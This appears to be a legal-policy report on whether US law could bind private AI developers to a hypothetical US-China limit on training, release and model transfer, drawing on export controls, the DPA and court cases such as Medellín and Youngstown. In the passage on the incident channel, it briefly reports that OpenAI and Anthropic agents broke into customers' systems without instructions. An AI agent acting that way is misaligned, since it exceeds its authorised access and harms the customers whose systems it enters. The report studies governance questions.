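# Enforcing international AI limits on private developers without new legislation

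## What an AI limit would require of private companies

An international AI limit is a commitment between governments to restrict the building, testing, release or sharing of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments have long made such commitments about weapons, and in most cases the state owned the missiles or warheads it promised to give up. In the United States, however, private companies build the most capable AI systems with their own staff and capital. *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the expected guests at a White House meeting on AI on September 29, 2026.

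A president who promises another government that the United States will not train AI systems above a certain size is making a promise about what private companies will do. That promise is only as reliable as his power to make them comply. Congress has passed no statute that caps AI training, and KSL reported that bipartisan Senate talks on AI regulation had stalled by late September. Without a new law, a president would have to rely on powers that Congress granted earlier, mostly for other purposes. The main candidates are export control law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 and the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950.

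### Promises abroad and law at home

American law distinguishes several kinds of promise to a foreign government. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, is an international agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement is one made without that vote, on the president's own constitutional power or under a statute or an earlier treaty. A political commitment is a promise that neither side intends to be binding in international law. A government that breaks one may face diplomatic consequences, but it has not broken a legal obligation.

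Different instruments govern companies at home. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over his veto. Congress can use a statute to give the president or an agency authority to make rules and issue orders, which is called a delegated power. An executive order is the president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can impose duties on a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives him the power to do so.

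Many international commitments are non-self-executing, meaning that US courts will not apply them until Congress passes a statute to implement them. If a president signed an agreement to stop large training runs, a company that began one afterward might not break any US law.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have so far promised each other very little that would affect AI developers. Their last official dialogue on AI before 2026 took place in May 2024, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports little follow-up. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing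 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

At their second meeting of the year, in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next session due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel through which each government can contact the other about serious AI incidents. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually use it for systems that far exceed human ability.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) drew both arrangements from a White House fact sheet released on September 25, and noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Both governments confirmed the channel, though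 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says Xi proposed further dialogue, joint work against misuse, and human control of AI.

Trump's remarks that week suggested he did not want limits on AI. Before the talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. On September 29, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

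The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both saw some guardrails as a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports this exchange, citing Reuters, while other outlets reported it as an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump rejected the idea of global regulation. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling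 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to guard against AI safety risks but no answer from Trump on the point.

A day later, Bessent gave the most specific result, telling CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters story. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by November 28 how the military commitment would work.

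None of these accounts reports a limit on what a company may train, release or send abroad. The military understanding concerns the two armed forces, which their governments already command. The incident channel also runs between officials, but it depends partly on companies, because Washington can warn Beijing about an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control only if it knows about the escape. In the cases that alarmed Congress in September, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported that their agents had broken into customers' systems without instructions to do so. The channel by itself would give officials no power to force a company to disclose such an incident.

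### An example agreement

No international AI limit has been negotiated, so testing US law against one requires a hypothetical limit, whose numbers can come from a published draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full agreement for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

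The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out while a model learns. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The draft measures hardware in H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and its controls begin at clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, that much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

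Suppose the United States and China made an executive agreement in which each promised to impose four rules on the companies in its territory. The first two rules use MIRI's numbers. The other two cover release and transfer, which a cap on training does not limit.

| Clause of the example agreement | What a company would have to do | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling clause | Carry out no training run above the limit | 10^24 FLOP |
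| Reporting clause | Report large training runs and register large groups of AI chips | 10^22 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Release clause | Submit a model for government testing before release, and hold it back if the government so orders | None; the governments list the models |
| Transfer clause | Send no model weights to foreign persons, and give them no access to listed models, without a license | None; the governments list the models for access |

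The transfer clause covers two different ways of sharing a model. A developer can hand over the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and no order to the developer can bring the weights back. A developer can also keep the weights and provide access through an API (application programming interface), where the customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers and receives an answer. The developer can then refuse a customer or cut one off later.

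An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. The registration duty thus begins at clusters too small to realistically break the ceiling. It would also cover universities and small firms well short of the frontier, so the reporting clause would bind far more organizations than the ceiling clause.

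The ceiling is far below the compute that companies already use to train their models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which the company released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, or five times the ceiling, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. It was not OpenAI's strongest model even then. GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 had passed that mark, as MIRI notes.

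All four clauses of the example agreement would apply to a repeat of the gpt-oss-120B project. OpenAI could not lawfully complete the training run. A smaller version that stayed under the ceiling would still need a report if it used more than 10^22 FLOP, and if the governments had listed the model, it would have to pass government testing before release. Posting the weights online would then require a license under the transfer clause, because it would make them available to foreign persons. The ceiling applies only to new training, so the copies of gpt-oss-120B already in circulation could stay in use.

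Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low ceiling. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computing can achieve. Negotiators might well settle on a much higher number. That would change how many companies the ceiling affects and how hard they fight it, but any binding ceiling requires some American official to have the power to stop a private training run.

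The example agreement is otherwise milder than the MIRI draft it is based on. The draft would require owners to move chip clusters above the 16-H100 line into monitored facilities, while the example agreement only requires owners to register them. Under the draft, training runs between the two thresholds would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft also restricts some research into algorithms and chips, caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, and lets the head of an international technical body change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. Each of these provisions would add legal difficulties in the United States to those the four simpler clauses already raise.

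Under MIRI's draft, each government agrees not to conduct prohibited training and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. In a country where companies do nearly all of the frontier training, keeping that promise would consist almost entirely of preventing companies from doing prohibited training. Each government must also create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, but it can choose which legal powers to use.

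### What "enforceable" means

Companies might respect a limit even if the law didn't require it. Some AI executives say publicly that the technology is dangerous, and a firm that sells to the government has reasons to stay on good terms with it. But a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation whenever it decides a rival is pulling ahead, so Chinese negotiators would have little reason to make lasting concessions in exchange. For the example agreement, an enforceable limit means one with a named duty, an official who can order it, a penalty for disobedience, and a court that will uphold the order.

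The duty has to specify what an identifiable company must or must not do. "Minimum guardrails" fails this test because nobody could say what would count as a violation. The ceiling clause comes much closer, but a company's lawyers would need more detail to apply it. An order would have to specify whether several shorter runs on the same model count as one, and whether the duty falls on the developer, on the owner of the data center that rents out the chips, or on both.

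The official needs a delegated power that covers the act in question. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump asked developers to submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. This request resembles the release clause in substance, but submission is voluntary.

The statute that grants the power normally also sets the penalties, which may include fines, prison terms or the loss of a license. A small fine might not deter a large developer. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in September, according to KSL, and a company of that size could treat a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars as a minor cost of finishing a training run.

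Finally, a company can challenge the order in court. A judge would consider whether the statute covers the conduct, whether the official followed the required procedure, and whether the Constitution allows the order. The judge can also suspend the order during the case. Suspending a ceiling on training could decide the matter in practice, because the company may be able to finish the disputed training run before the final judgment.

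## Choosing the form of the international commitment

Before officials order a company to do anything, the president has to decide what kind of commitment to make to the other government. If he does not plan to ask Congress for a new law, he has four forms to choose from. The State Department normally settles the commitment's legal basis through an internal process called the "Circular 175" procedure, consulting other agencies and sometimes Congress (Brookings 2020).

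| Form | Who approves it | Binding in international law? | How the United States ends it | What it adds to the government's case in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president or an agency | No | At any time, without breaking a legal obligation | Evidence of the government's policy, but no authority over companies |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on his own constitutional power | Yes | Notice from the president, usually under the agreement's own terms | Little, unless the subject falls within the president's own powers |
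| Agreement resting on an existing statute | The president; Congress gave its approval when it passed the statute | Yes | The same, though Congress can also change the statute | The authority of the statute, as far as its wording reaches |
| Agreement resting on an existing treaty | The president; the Senate gave its consent to the earlier treaty | Yes | The same, or the end of the treaty | The authority of the treaty, if courts apply it directly or a statute carries it out |

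Presidents seldom make international agreements on their constitutional power alone. Mayer Brown (2023) quotes an estimate that more than 90% of the binding agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, but most of these rest on something Congress approved earlier. Chan Robles' *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* cites a Senate committee study covering 1946 to 1972, in which 88.3% of executive agreements rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2% on a treaty, and only 5.5% on the president's authority alone.

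An AI limit would fit badly in that small group. Sole executive agreements have held up in court mainly where presidents recognized foreign governments or settled claims, as in the 1981 Algiers Accords that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. Companies train AI models mostly to sell their use, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. In 1953, a federal appeals court struck down an agreement with Canada on potato imports, reasoning that the power to regulate commerce does not belong to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) notes that the court also based its decision on the government's failure to follow a procedure Congress had set for restricting food imports. Later courts might not treat the broader reasoning as binding for that reason.

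A political commitment avoids this problem, because the president's power to conduct diplomacy probably includes the power to make promises with no legal force. The leading case is *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974). American officials had persuaded associations of foreign steelmakers to write letters limiting their exports to the United States, on the understanding that the government would not impose mandatory limits. A consumer group sued, arguing that the officials had exceeded their authority. The appeals court in Washington upheld the arrangement because the letters were voluntary and unenforceable. A dissenting judge objected that the letters set specific tonnages and would restrain trade whether or not a court enforced them, and that Congress had already enacted a full system for restricting imports.

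Under the majority's reasoning, a president could collect letters from American AI developers promising to respect a limit on training, but he would be safe from a lawsuit only because the developers could break their promises without penalty.

The government is in a better position when an agreement rests on a statute. The Supreme Court generally treats presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. If a statute lets an agency restrict certain conduct, the agency can cite that statute when a company sues, and can use the agreement to help explain why it exercised its power. The United States has no treaty with China on AI, so the example agreement cannot rest on one.

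None of these forms protects a foreign partner well against a change of president. The Constitution does not provide a method for leaving international agreements. The Justice Department has claimed that the president can usually leave them on his own, and according to Lawfare, courts have declined to rule on the question. Some scholars argue for a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement takes as much approval from Congress as joining it did, but no court has imposed it.

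The agreement and the domestic order that carries it out also end separately, so China would have to watch both. If a president withdrew from the example agreement, an order issued to companies under a statute would stay in force until officials revoked it. If officials revoked the order first, the United States would be breaking its promise while still a party to the agreement.

### Reporting the commitment to Congress

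A president can make the decision without Congress, but must by law disclose most agreements to it. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 out of concern that presidents were using executive agreements to bypass the Senate, sometimes without Congress's knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The original act covered only binding agreements, which the State Department had to send to Congress within 60 days after they took effect. Congress rewrote the act in December 2022, and since September 2023 it has also covered important non-binding documents.

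*Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law* (Cogan, 2023) sets out the new deadlines. The agency that negotiates a document has 15 days to send the text to the State Department. The department must give the text to Congress within a month of the document's conclusion, and must report again within a month of its entry into force. Each time, it must describe the legal authority for the commitment in detail. It must then publish the text and that description within 120 days, with exceptions for classified agreements and those on military operations, among others.

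A non-binding document falls under these rules if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The act exempts non-binding documents that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies conclude. A US-China limit on AI training would almost certainly qualify, even as a political commitment. But if the Pentagon recorded the November understanding on human control of military AI in its own non-binding document, it could keep the text from Congress.

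The act gives Congress information but no vote, and the executive branch has complied poorly. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that the State Department missed the 120-day deadline about half the time, the Cato Institute (2026) reports. For non-binding documents, the department offered only a blanket statement that the president may represent the nation in foreign affairs. If it listed no statute for the example agreement, a company challenging an order to stop training would cite the omission in court, which could hurt the government's case.

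### Commitments that existing law can carry out

For binding agreements, the department usually names a statute. Its February 27, 2026 report to Congress lists 14 agreements that had entered into force. The department cites at least one statute for twelve of them. It cites only the Constitution for the charter of the Board of Peace, an international body that Trump chairs, and the entry for an agreement with Lesotho is blank. The department did not expect to need new legal authority for any of the 14.

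Most of these agreements concern cooperation between governments, such as sharing disease specimens, but one restricts private Americans. In January 2026, the United States agreed with Nepal to limit imports of Nepalese archaeological and ethnological objects. A 1983 law lets the president make this type of agreement and has customs officers enforce it against importers. A president can thus use an executive agreement to impose new duties on private parties when Congress has passed a statute for that purpose. Congress has passed no such statute for AI, so the more useful precedents are those in which officials used general powers.

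Forty-two governments, including the United States and Russia but not China, use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The members agree by consensus on which items to control. The arrangement does not bind them in international law, and each government decides for itself how to license exports.

In December 2013, the members added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defenses. This changed nothing for American companies until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, acted on it. BIS proposed a rule in May 2015. Security researchers and technology firms objected that they would need licenses for ordinary work, such as sharing details of a software flaw with colleagues abroad. BIS did not finalize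 the rule, and American negotiators persuaded the other members to narrow the entry in 2017. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Because BIS issued it under a power that Congress had granted, companies that then exported the listed tools without a required license risked fines, and their employees risked prison.

BIS does not need an international decision to use that power. In September 2024, with Russia's membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement making consensus difficult, BIS put controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the group to agree. Several allied governments adopted similar rules, but the statute would have supported the American rule even if they had not.

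The United States carried out its side of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal by using existing powers to lift restrictions rather than impose them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the United States, five other powers and the European Union promised relief from sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the text before President Barack Obama could waive sanctions imposed by Congress. Opponents in the Senate then fell short of the 60 votes needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote.

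The American side of the Iran nuclear deal took effect in stages. In October 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry signed waivers that Congress had authorized in the sanctions laws. They were to take effect only once international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, which happened on January 16, 2016. That day Obama revoked several of his own sanctions orders, and the Treasury removed about 400 names from its sanctions lists. Most of the relief went to foreign companies because the main US embargo on Iran stayed in place, and American companies did not have to do anything new.

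The Iran nuclear deal was as easy to undo as it was to make. The sanctions waivers expired every few months unless the administration renewed them. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and had restored the sanctions by November under the same statutes, without a vote in Congress.

In both cases, officials adjusted controls that Congress had already established. Kerry and Obama eased restrictions, while BIS added one on exports, which Congress had already authorized it to license. BIS could not have used the Wassenaar list to stop an American firm from writing intrusion software for its own use in the United States.

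### A treaty that still needed a statute

The government had to go back to Congress for the Chemical Weapons Convention because the treaty applied to domestic industry. The treaty bans chemical weapons, and because many ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make them, it requires governments to declare private plants and open them to international inspectors. The United States signed it in 1993. The Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, which gave the treaty the strongest form of approval in American law for an international commitment.

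Even so, an American chemical company had no new legal duties when the treaty took effect that month. The treaty requires each government to pass criminal laws against banned activities by people on its territory. Congress did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, which made it a crime for private persons to make or possess chemical weapons, let the government demand reports from companies, and set penalties for refusing an inspection. If a plant's owner refused to admit inspectors, officials could ask a judge for a warrant. The Commerce Department issued detailed rules in December 1999, and companies filed their first declarations in 2000, although the treaty's deadline for declaring industrial plants had passed in 1997.

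The example agreement would share much of this. Its reporting clause resembles the declarations required of chemical plants, and its ceiling clause would forbid an activity inside the United States even when the company sends nothing abroad. A more binding form of international commitment would not supply the missing domestic authority. The Senate's consent to a binding treaty did not supply that authority over chemical plants, and an executive agreement would start with less support.

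### The dispute over trade deals without Congress

A president might reply that he can make a binding promise first and then use whatever powers he has to keep it, as recent administrations have done with trade deals. Congress used to approve major trade agreements under a fast-track procedure called Trade Promotion Authority, which last expired in 2021. The Biden and Trump administrations then made deals without it. Trump's 2025 deals with Britain and the European Union were initially non-binding. Those with Cambodia and Malaysia went further, stating that the United States "shall" apply a specified tariff rate, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Trade Agreements with Cambodia and Malaysia Break New Ground* notes.

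The executive branch has defended such agreements in several ways. Under Biden, it relied on the statute that created the office of the US Trade Representative and made its head responsible for trade negotiations. Cogan reports that the administration told senators the office had made numerous agreements on that authority alone for at least 30 years. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the statute is enough. It assigns responsibility for negotiating agreements but does not mention concluding them. The laws that gave the statute most of its present wording also carefully limited which trade deals a president could make.

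A more practical defense is that Congress need not approve an agreement when officials can carry it out under existing law. The Obama administration argued this for a 2011 agreement against counterfeiting, saying that existing copyright and trademark laws satisfied it. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took the same view of the 2025 trade deals, saying he did not foresee any change to US law. In *The "America First Trade Policy" in Practice*, Arato, Claussen and Meyer (2025) dispute that these deals fit existing law, because they appear to make higher tariffs permanent, in conflict with earlier agreements that Congress wrote into law.

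Twenty-one senators from both parties also rejected the principle in a December 2022 letter to Biden. They accepted that some agreements need no new law to carry them out, but argued that committing the United States to use its powers in a particular way is itself a decision about foreign commerce and so belongs to Congress. A later Congress that wanted a different rule would have to put the country in breach or wait for the president to renegotiate.

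The executive branch can also argue that Congress has accepted the practice by leaving it alone for decades. Critics answer that Congress could not accept agreements it did not know about. One study counted 1,225 trade agreements of this kind, some never made public. But in 2023, Congress passed an act approving a trade agreement with Taiwan that President Biden had not submitted to it. In the same act, Congress declared that the president cannot make binding trade agreements without its approval, and neither chamber recorded a dissenting vote. Biden signed the act but objected to parts that controlled how he negotiated.

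The critics have the better argument where an agreement binds the United States on trade, since the Constitution gives that subject to Congress. They may never win in court, though, because courts tend to treat the choice of form as a political question. A president might try to avoid the argument by describing an AI limit as arms control, but a 1961 statute forbids obligating the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. Nobody has tested whether a commercial AI model counts as an armament.

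The tariff deals were weakened in a different way. Importers sued over the tariffs themselves, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling did not cancel any trade deal, but it removed the power Trump had relied on to set the agreed rates. In March, Malaysia's trade minister called his country's deal "null and void", according to Foreign Policy's *Trump's Southeast Asia Trade Deals Are in Limbo* (2026). An AI agreement would be vulnerable in the same way, because a developer would not need to challenge the president's promise to China if it could defeat the order implementing it.

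Even Greer saw the advantage of a statute. In December 2025, an interviewer pointed out that a future president could reverse the tariffs and asked whether the administration planned to have Congress codify them. Greer replied that if he were Congress, he would codify them (*Should Congress Codify Trump's Trade Deals?*, 2025).

### The best form for each clause

The president doesn't have to give all four clauses the same legal force. The 2023 agreement with Taiwan mixed binding and non-binding commitments in one text, and the example agreement could do the same. A clause should be binding only if the United States already has the domestic power to carry it out. Without that power, a binding clause would put the United States in breach as soon as one developer refused to cooperate.

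The transfer clause is the easiest to carry out under existing law. Congress has already let BIS license exports of technology, so this clause could be a binding agreement resting on export control law. If senators objected to a binding agreement, BIS could issue the same rule, with the same penalties for companies, under a political commitment modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The reporting clause could also rest on a statute, since the DPA already lets the government collect information from industry. Negotiators would have to promise only reports that this power covers. They could leave anything beyond it, such as a permanent register of every cluster above 16 H100s, as a political commitment until lawyers found firm authority for it.

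A political commitment is the better choice for the release clause for now. The review process that Trump set up in June 2026 is voluntary, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a guide to the agencies involved in the US-China AI talks, finds that no single US institution clearly owns decisions about releasing models. The United States could honestly promise to run tests and share methods, but it could not honestly promise that developers would hold every listed model until it was approved.

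The ceiling clause is the hardest to match to existing law, because it would create a domestic prohibition, and the similar prohibition on chemical weapons required a statute. A president acting alone should make it a political commitment to seek compliance from companies. If China insisted on a binding ceiling, the negotiators could agree that it would take effect only after both governments certified that they had completed their domestic legal procedures. Cassidy Levy Kent's *The US–Malaysia Agreement* explains that the Malaysian deal set this condition. It would keep the United States from promising a ceiling before it could enforce one, but the ceiling would have to wait for Congress unless an existing statute proved broad enough.

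## Medellín v. Texas and the limits of an agreement without a statute

A president without a statute for the ceiling clause might argue that the agreement with China is itself a law that companies must obey. The main obstacle to that argument is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to enforce an international obligation in a death penalty case. The president's position was about as favorable as it could be, since all sides agreed that the obligation bound the United States and the president wanted to honor it.

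### The *Avena* judgment and the president's memorandum

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. A Texas court sentenced him to death. When he later objected to the lack of notice, the state courts held that he should have raised the issue at trial.

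Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between countries. In 2004, the ICJ ruled in *Avena* that the United States had to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín. As the Congressional Research Service explains, this duty applied even where a state's rules on late claims would have barred the review. President George W. Bush declared in a February 2005 memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment.

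Texas's highest criminal court refused, and in March 2008 the Supreme Court sided with it, 6 to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in a separate opinion, and Justice Stephen Breyer wrote a dissent joined by David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, according to the Federalist Society. The majority held that the ICJ's judgment was not by itself law that American courts could enforce, and that the president could not make it so on his own.

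Congress could have required the reviews by statute, but it did not. In August 2008, Medellín asked for a delay to give Congress time to act. The U.S. Supreme Court refused over the dissent of Justice Stevens and others, and Texas executed Medellín the same day. Mexico had a binding judgment and a cooperative American president, but it still did not get the reviews the United States owed it. Chinese negotiators could expect little better from a ceiling that rested on the agreement alone.

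### When a court will apply an international promise

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lists treaties alongside federal statutes as the supreme law of the land. But since 1829, the Supreme Court has treated only some treaty provisions as self-executing, meaning that judges apply them as they would a statute. It reads the others as promises that the government will act later.

A few words in a treaty can decide whether courts will apply it without a statute. *Foster v. Neilson* (1829) involved the treaty by which Spain ceded Florida to the United States. Its English text provided that Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which the Supreme Court read as a promise that Congress would confirm them. In another case four years later, the Court considered the Spanish text, which it understood to mean that the grants would simply remain valid, and applied the same article directly.

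The most important text in *Medellín* was Article 94 of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in its own cases. Roberts read those words as a commitment by governments to take future steps, not as an instruction to judges. If the losing country does not comply, the same article lets the winner go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts inferred that when the president and Senate accepted the Charter, they kept the option of not complying, which automatic enforcement in court would have taken away. He added that nobody had identified a country whose own courts treated ICJ judgments as directly binding.

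Breyer thought the majority was looking for evidence that a treaty would seldom contain. Countries differ in how treaties enter their domestic law: Britain requires an act of Parliament, while the Netherlands applies many treaties without legislation. Negotiators from dozens of countries therefore have little reason to specify how one country's courts should treat the text. Breyer preferred practical questions, such as whether the provision deals with matters judges normally handle and whether enforcing it would bring them into conflict with the other branches. Courts routinely review criminal convictions, so he would have enforced the *Avena* judgment.

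The example agreement would fail Roberts's test as it stands, because each government promises only to take later action, by imposing four rules on the companies in its territory. The MIRI draft makes the same kind of promise. An AI agreement would probably also leave violations to be handled through diplomacy. If China broke the ceiling, an American president would want to be free to suspend the ceiling at home, and a judge could infer that the president had not meant the courts to enforce it.

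Negotiators could rewrite the ceiling clause to say that no person in either country may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, and that the courts of both countries shall apply this rule directly. That would deal with the first holding in *Medellín*, but better drafting would not deal with the second, which concerns who has the power to make domestic law.

### Why the president could not supply the missing law

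The Bush administration agreed with Texas that the ICJ judgment was not self-executing, but argued that the president's memorandum had made it binding. It reasoned that the treaties implicitly authorized the president to carry out the obligations they created.

Roberts answered that an international commitment can become domestic law if the president makes a self-executing treaty with the Senate's consent, or if Congress passes a statute to carry out a treaty that is not self-executing. Under either route, the president needs someone else's agreement. The Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that the treaty will not change domestic law until Congress acts. A president who gives the treaty domestic force on his own contradicts that understanding, so he cannot claim that the treaty authorized him to do it.

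The majority also rejected an argument based on the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. That duty covers existing laws, and a non-self-executing obligation is not yet domestic law.

Breyer did not need to decide whether the memorandum was valid, because he thought the treaties were enough. But he thought a president acting under a ratified treaty could probably set aside state law in some cases, and gave the example of a prisoner exchange needed to avert a military threat. A president defending an AI limit would want to cite that passage, but it comes from a dissent and assumes a treaty approved by the Senate. The example agreement would not have that approval.

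### Jackson's three categories of presidential power

Roberts relied on a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an earlier case about a president who gave orders to private industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike was due to begin. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the national defense. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them.

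Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, holds that the president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize plants in labor disputes. The DPA contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had not used it and called it "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Truman could not rely on his role as commander in chief either, because settling labor disputes to keep factories running was a job for lawmakers. Black objected that the order carried out the president's own policy in a manner he had chosen. An order to obey the ceiling clause would have the same defect if no statute authorized it.

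Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), and later courts have used his separate opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential acts into three categories by their relation to what Congress has done. Each category is applied to the example agreement below.

| What Congress has done | The president's position | How an order under the example agreement could fall here |
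|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act, expressly or by implication | Strongest: he has his own powers and all that Congress can delegate | BIS enforces the transfer clause through export licenses, or officials collect the reports that the DPA allows |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain: he has only his own powers, some of which he may share with Congress | The president orders companies to obey the ceiling clause, and no statute deals with the subject |
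| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | Weakest: he has his own powers minus those of Congress | The president enforces a clause that Congress has rejected, or bypasses a procedure that Congress set for such orders |

The category depends on the order, so one agreement can produce orders in all three. If BIS uses its licensing power to enforce the transfer clause, the order belongs in the first category. If the president issued the same rule under the agreement alone, it would fall outside the first category. It might even fall into the third, because a developer could argue that Congress had provided a licensing system and expected him to use it. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category for a similar reason. Congress had passed statutes on when the government could take private property, and Truman had not followed them.

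The ceiling clause is harder to place, but it seems to fit the second category. Congress has neither enacted nor forbidden a cap on AI training, and stalled Senate talks are much weaker evidence of opposition than the 1947 vote against seizures. The Court put Bush's memorandum in the third category because it conflicted with what the Senate had understood when it approved the treaties. There is no such understanding for an executive agreement that never went to the Senate, so the president could fairly argue that this part of *Medellín* does not apply. But he would then have to show that his own constitutional powers extend to stopping a private training run.

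Jackson wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (Teaching American History) that the outcome of cases in the second category would probably depend on "the imperatives of events" rather than on legal theory alone. If officials had strong evidence that a particular training run was about to cause a disaster, a judge might hesitate to suspend an order against it, though Truman had also pleaded an emergency and lost. That hesitation could give the government some time, but it would not give China much assurance about training runs in ordinary years.

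### Executive agreements that courts have enforced

Presidents have won several cases in which an executive agreement changed the legal position of private parties without the Senate's consent. The first two arose from Franklin Roosevelt's recognition of the Soviet Union in 1933. In an accompanying agreement, the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to Russian assets held in America, to help pay Americans with claims against Russia.

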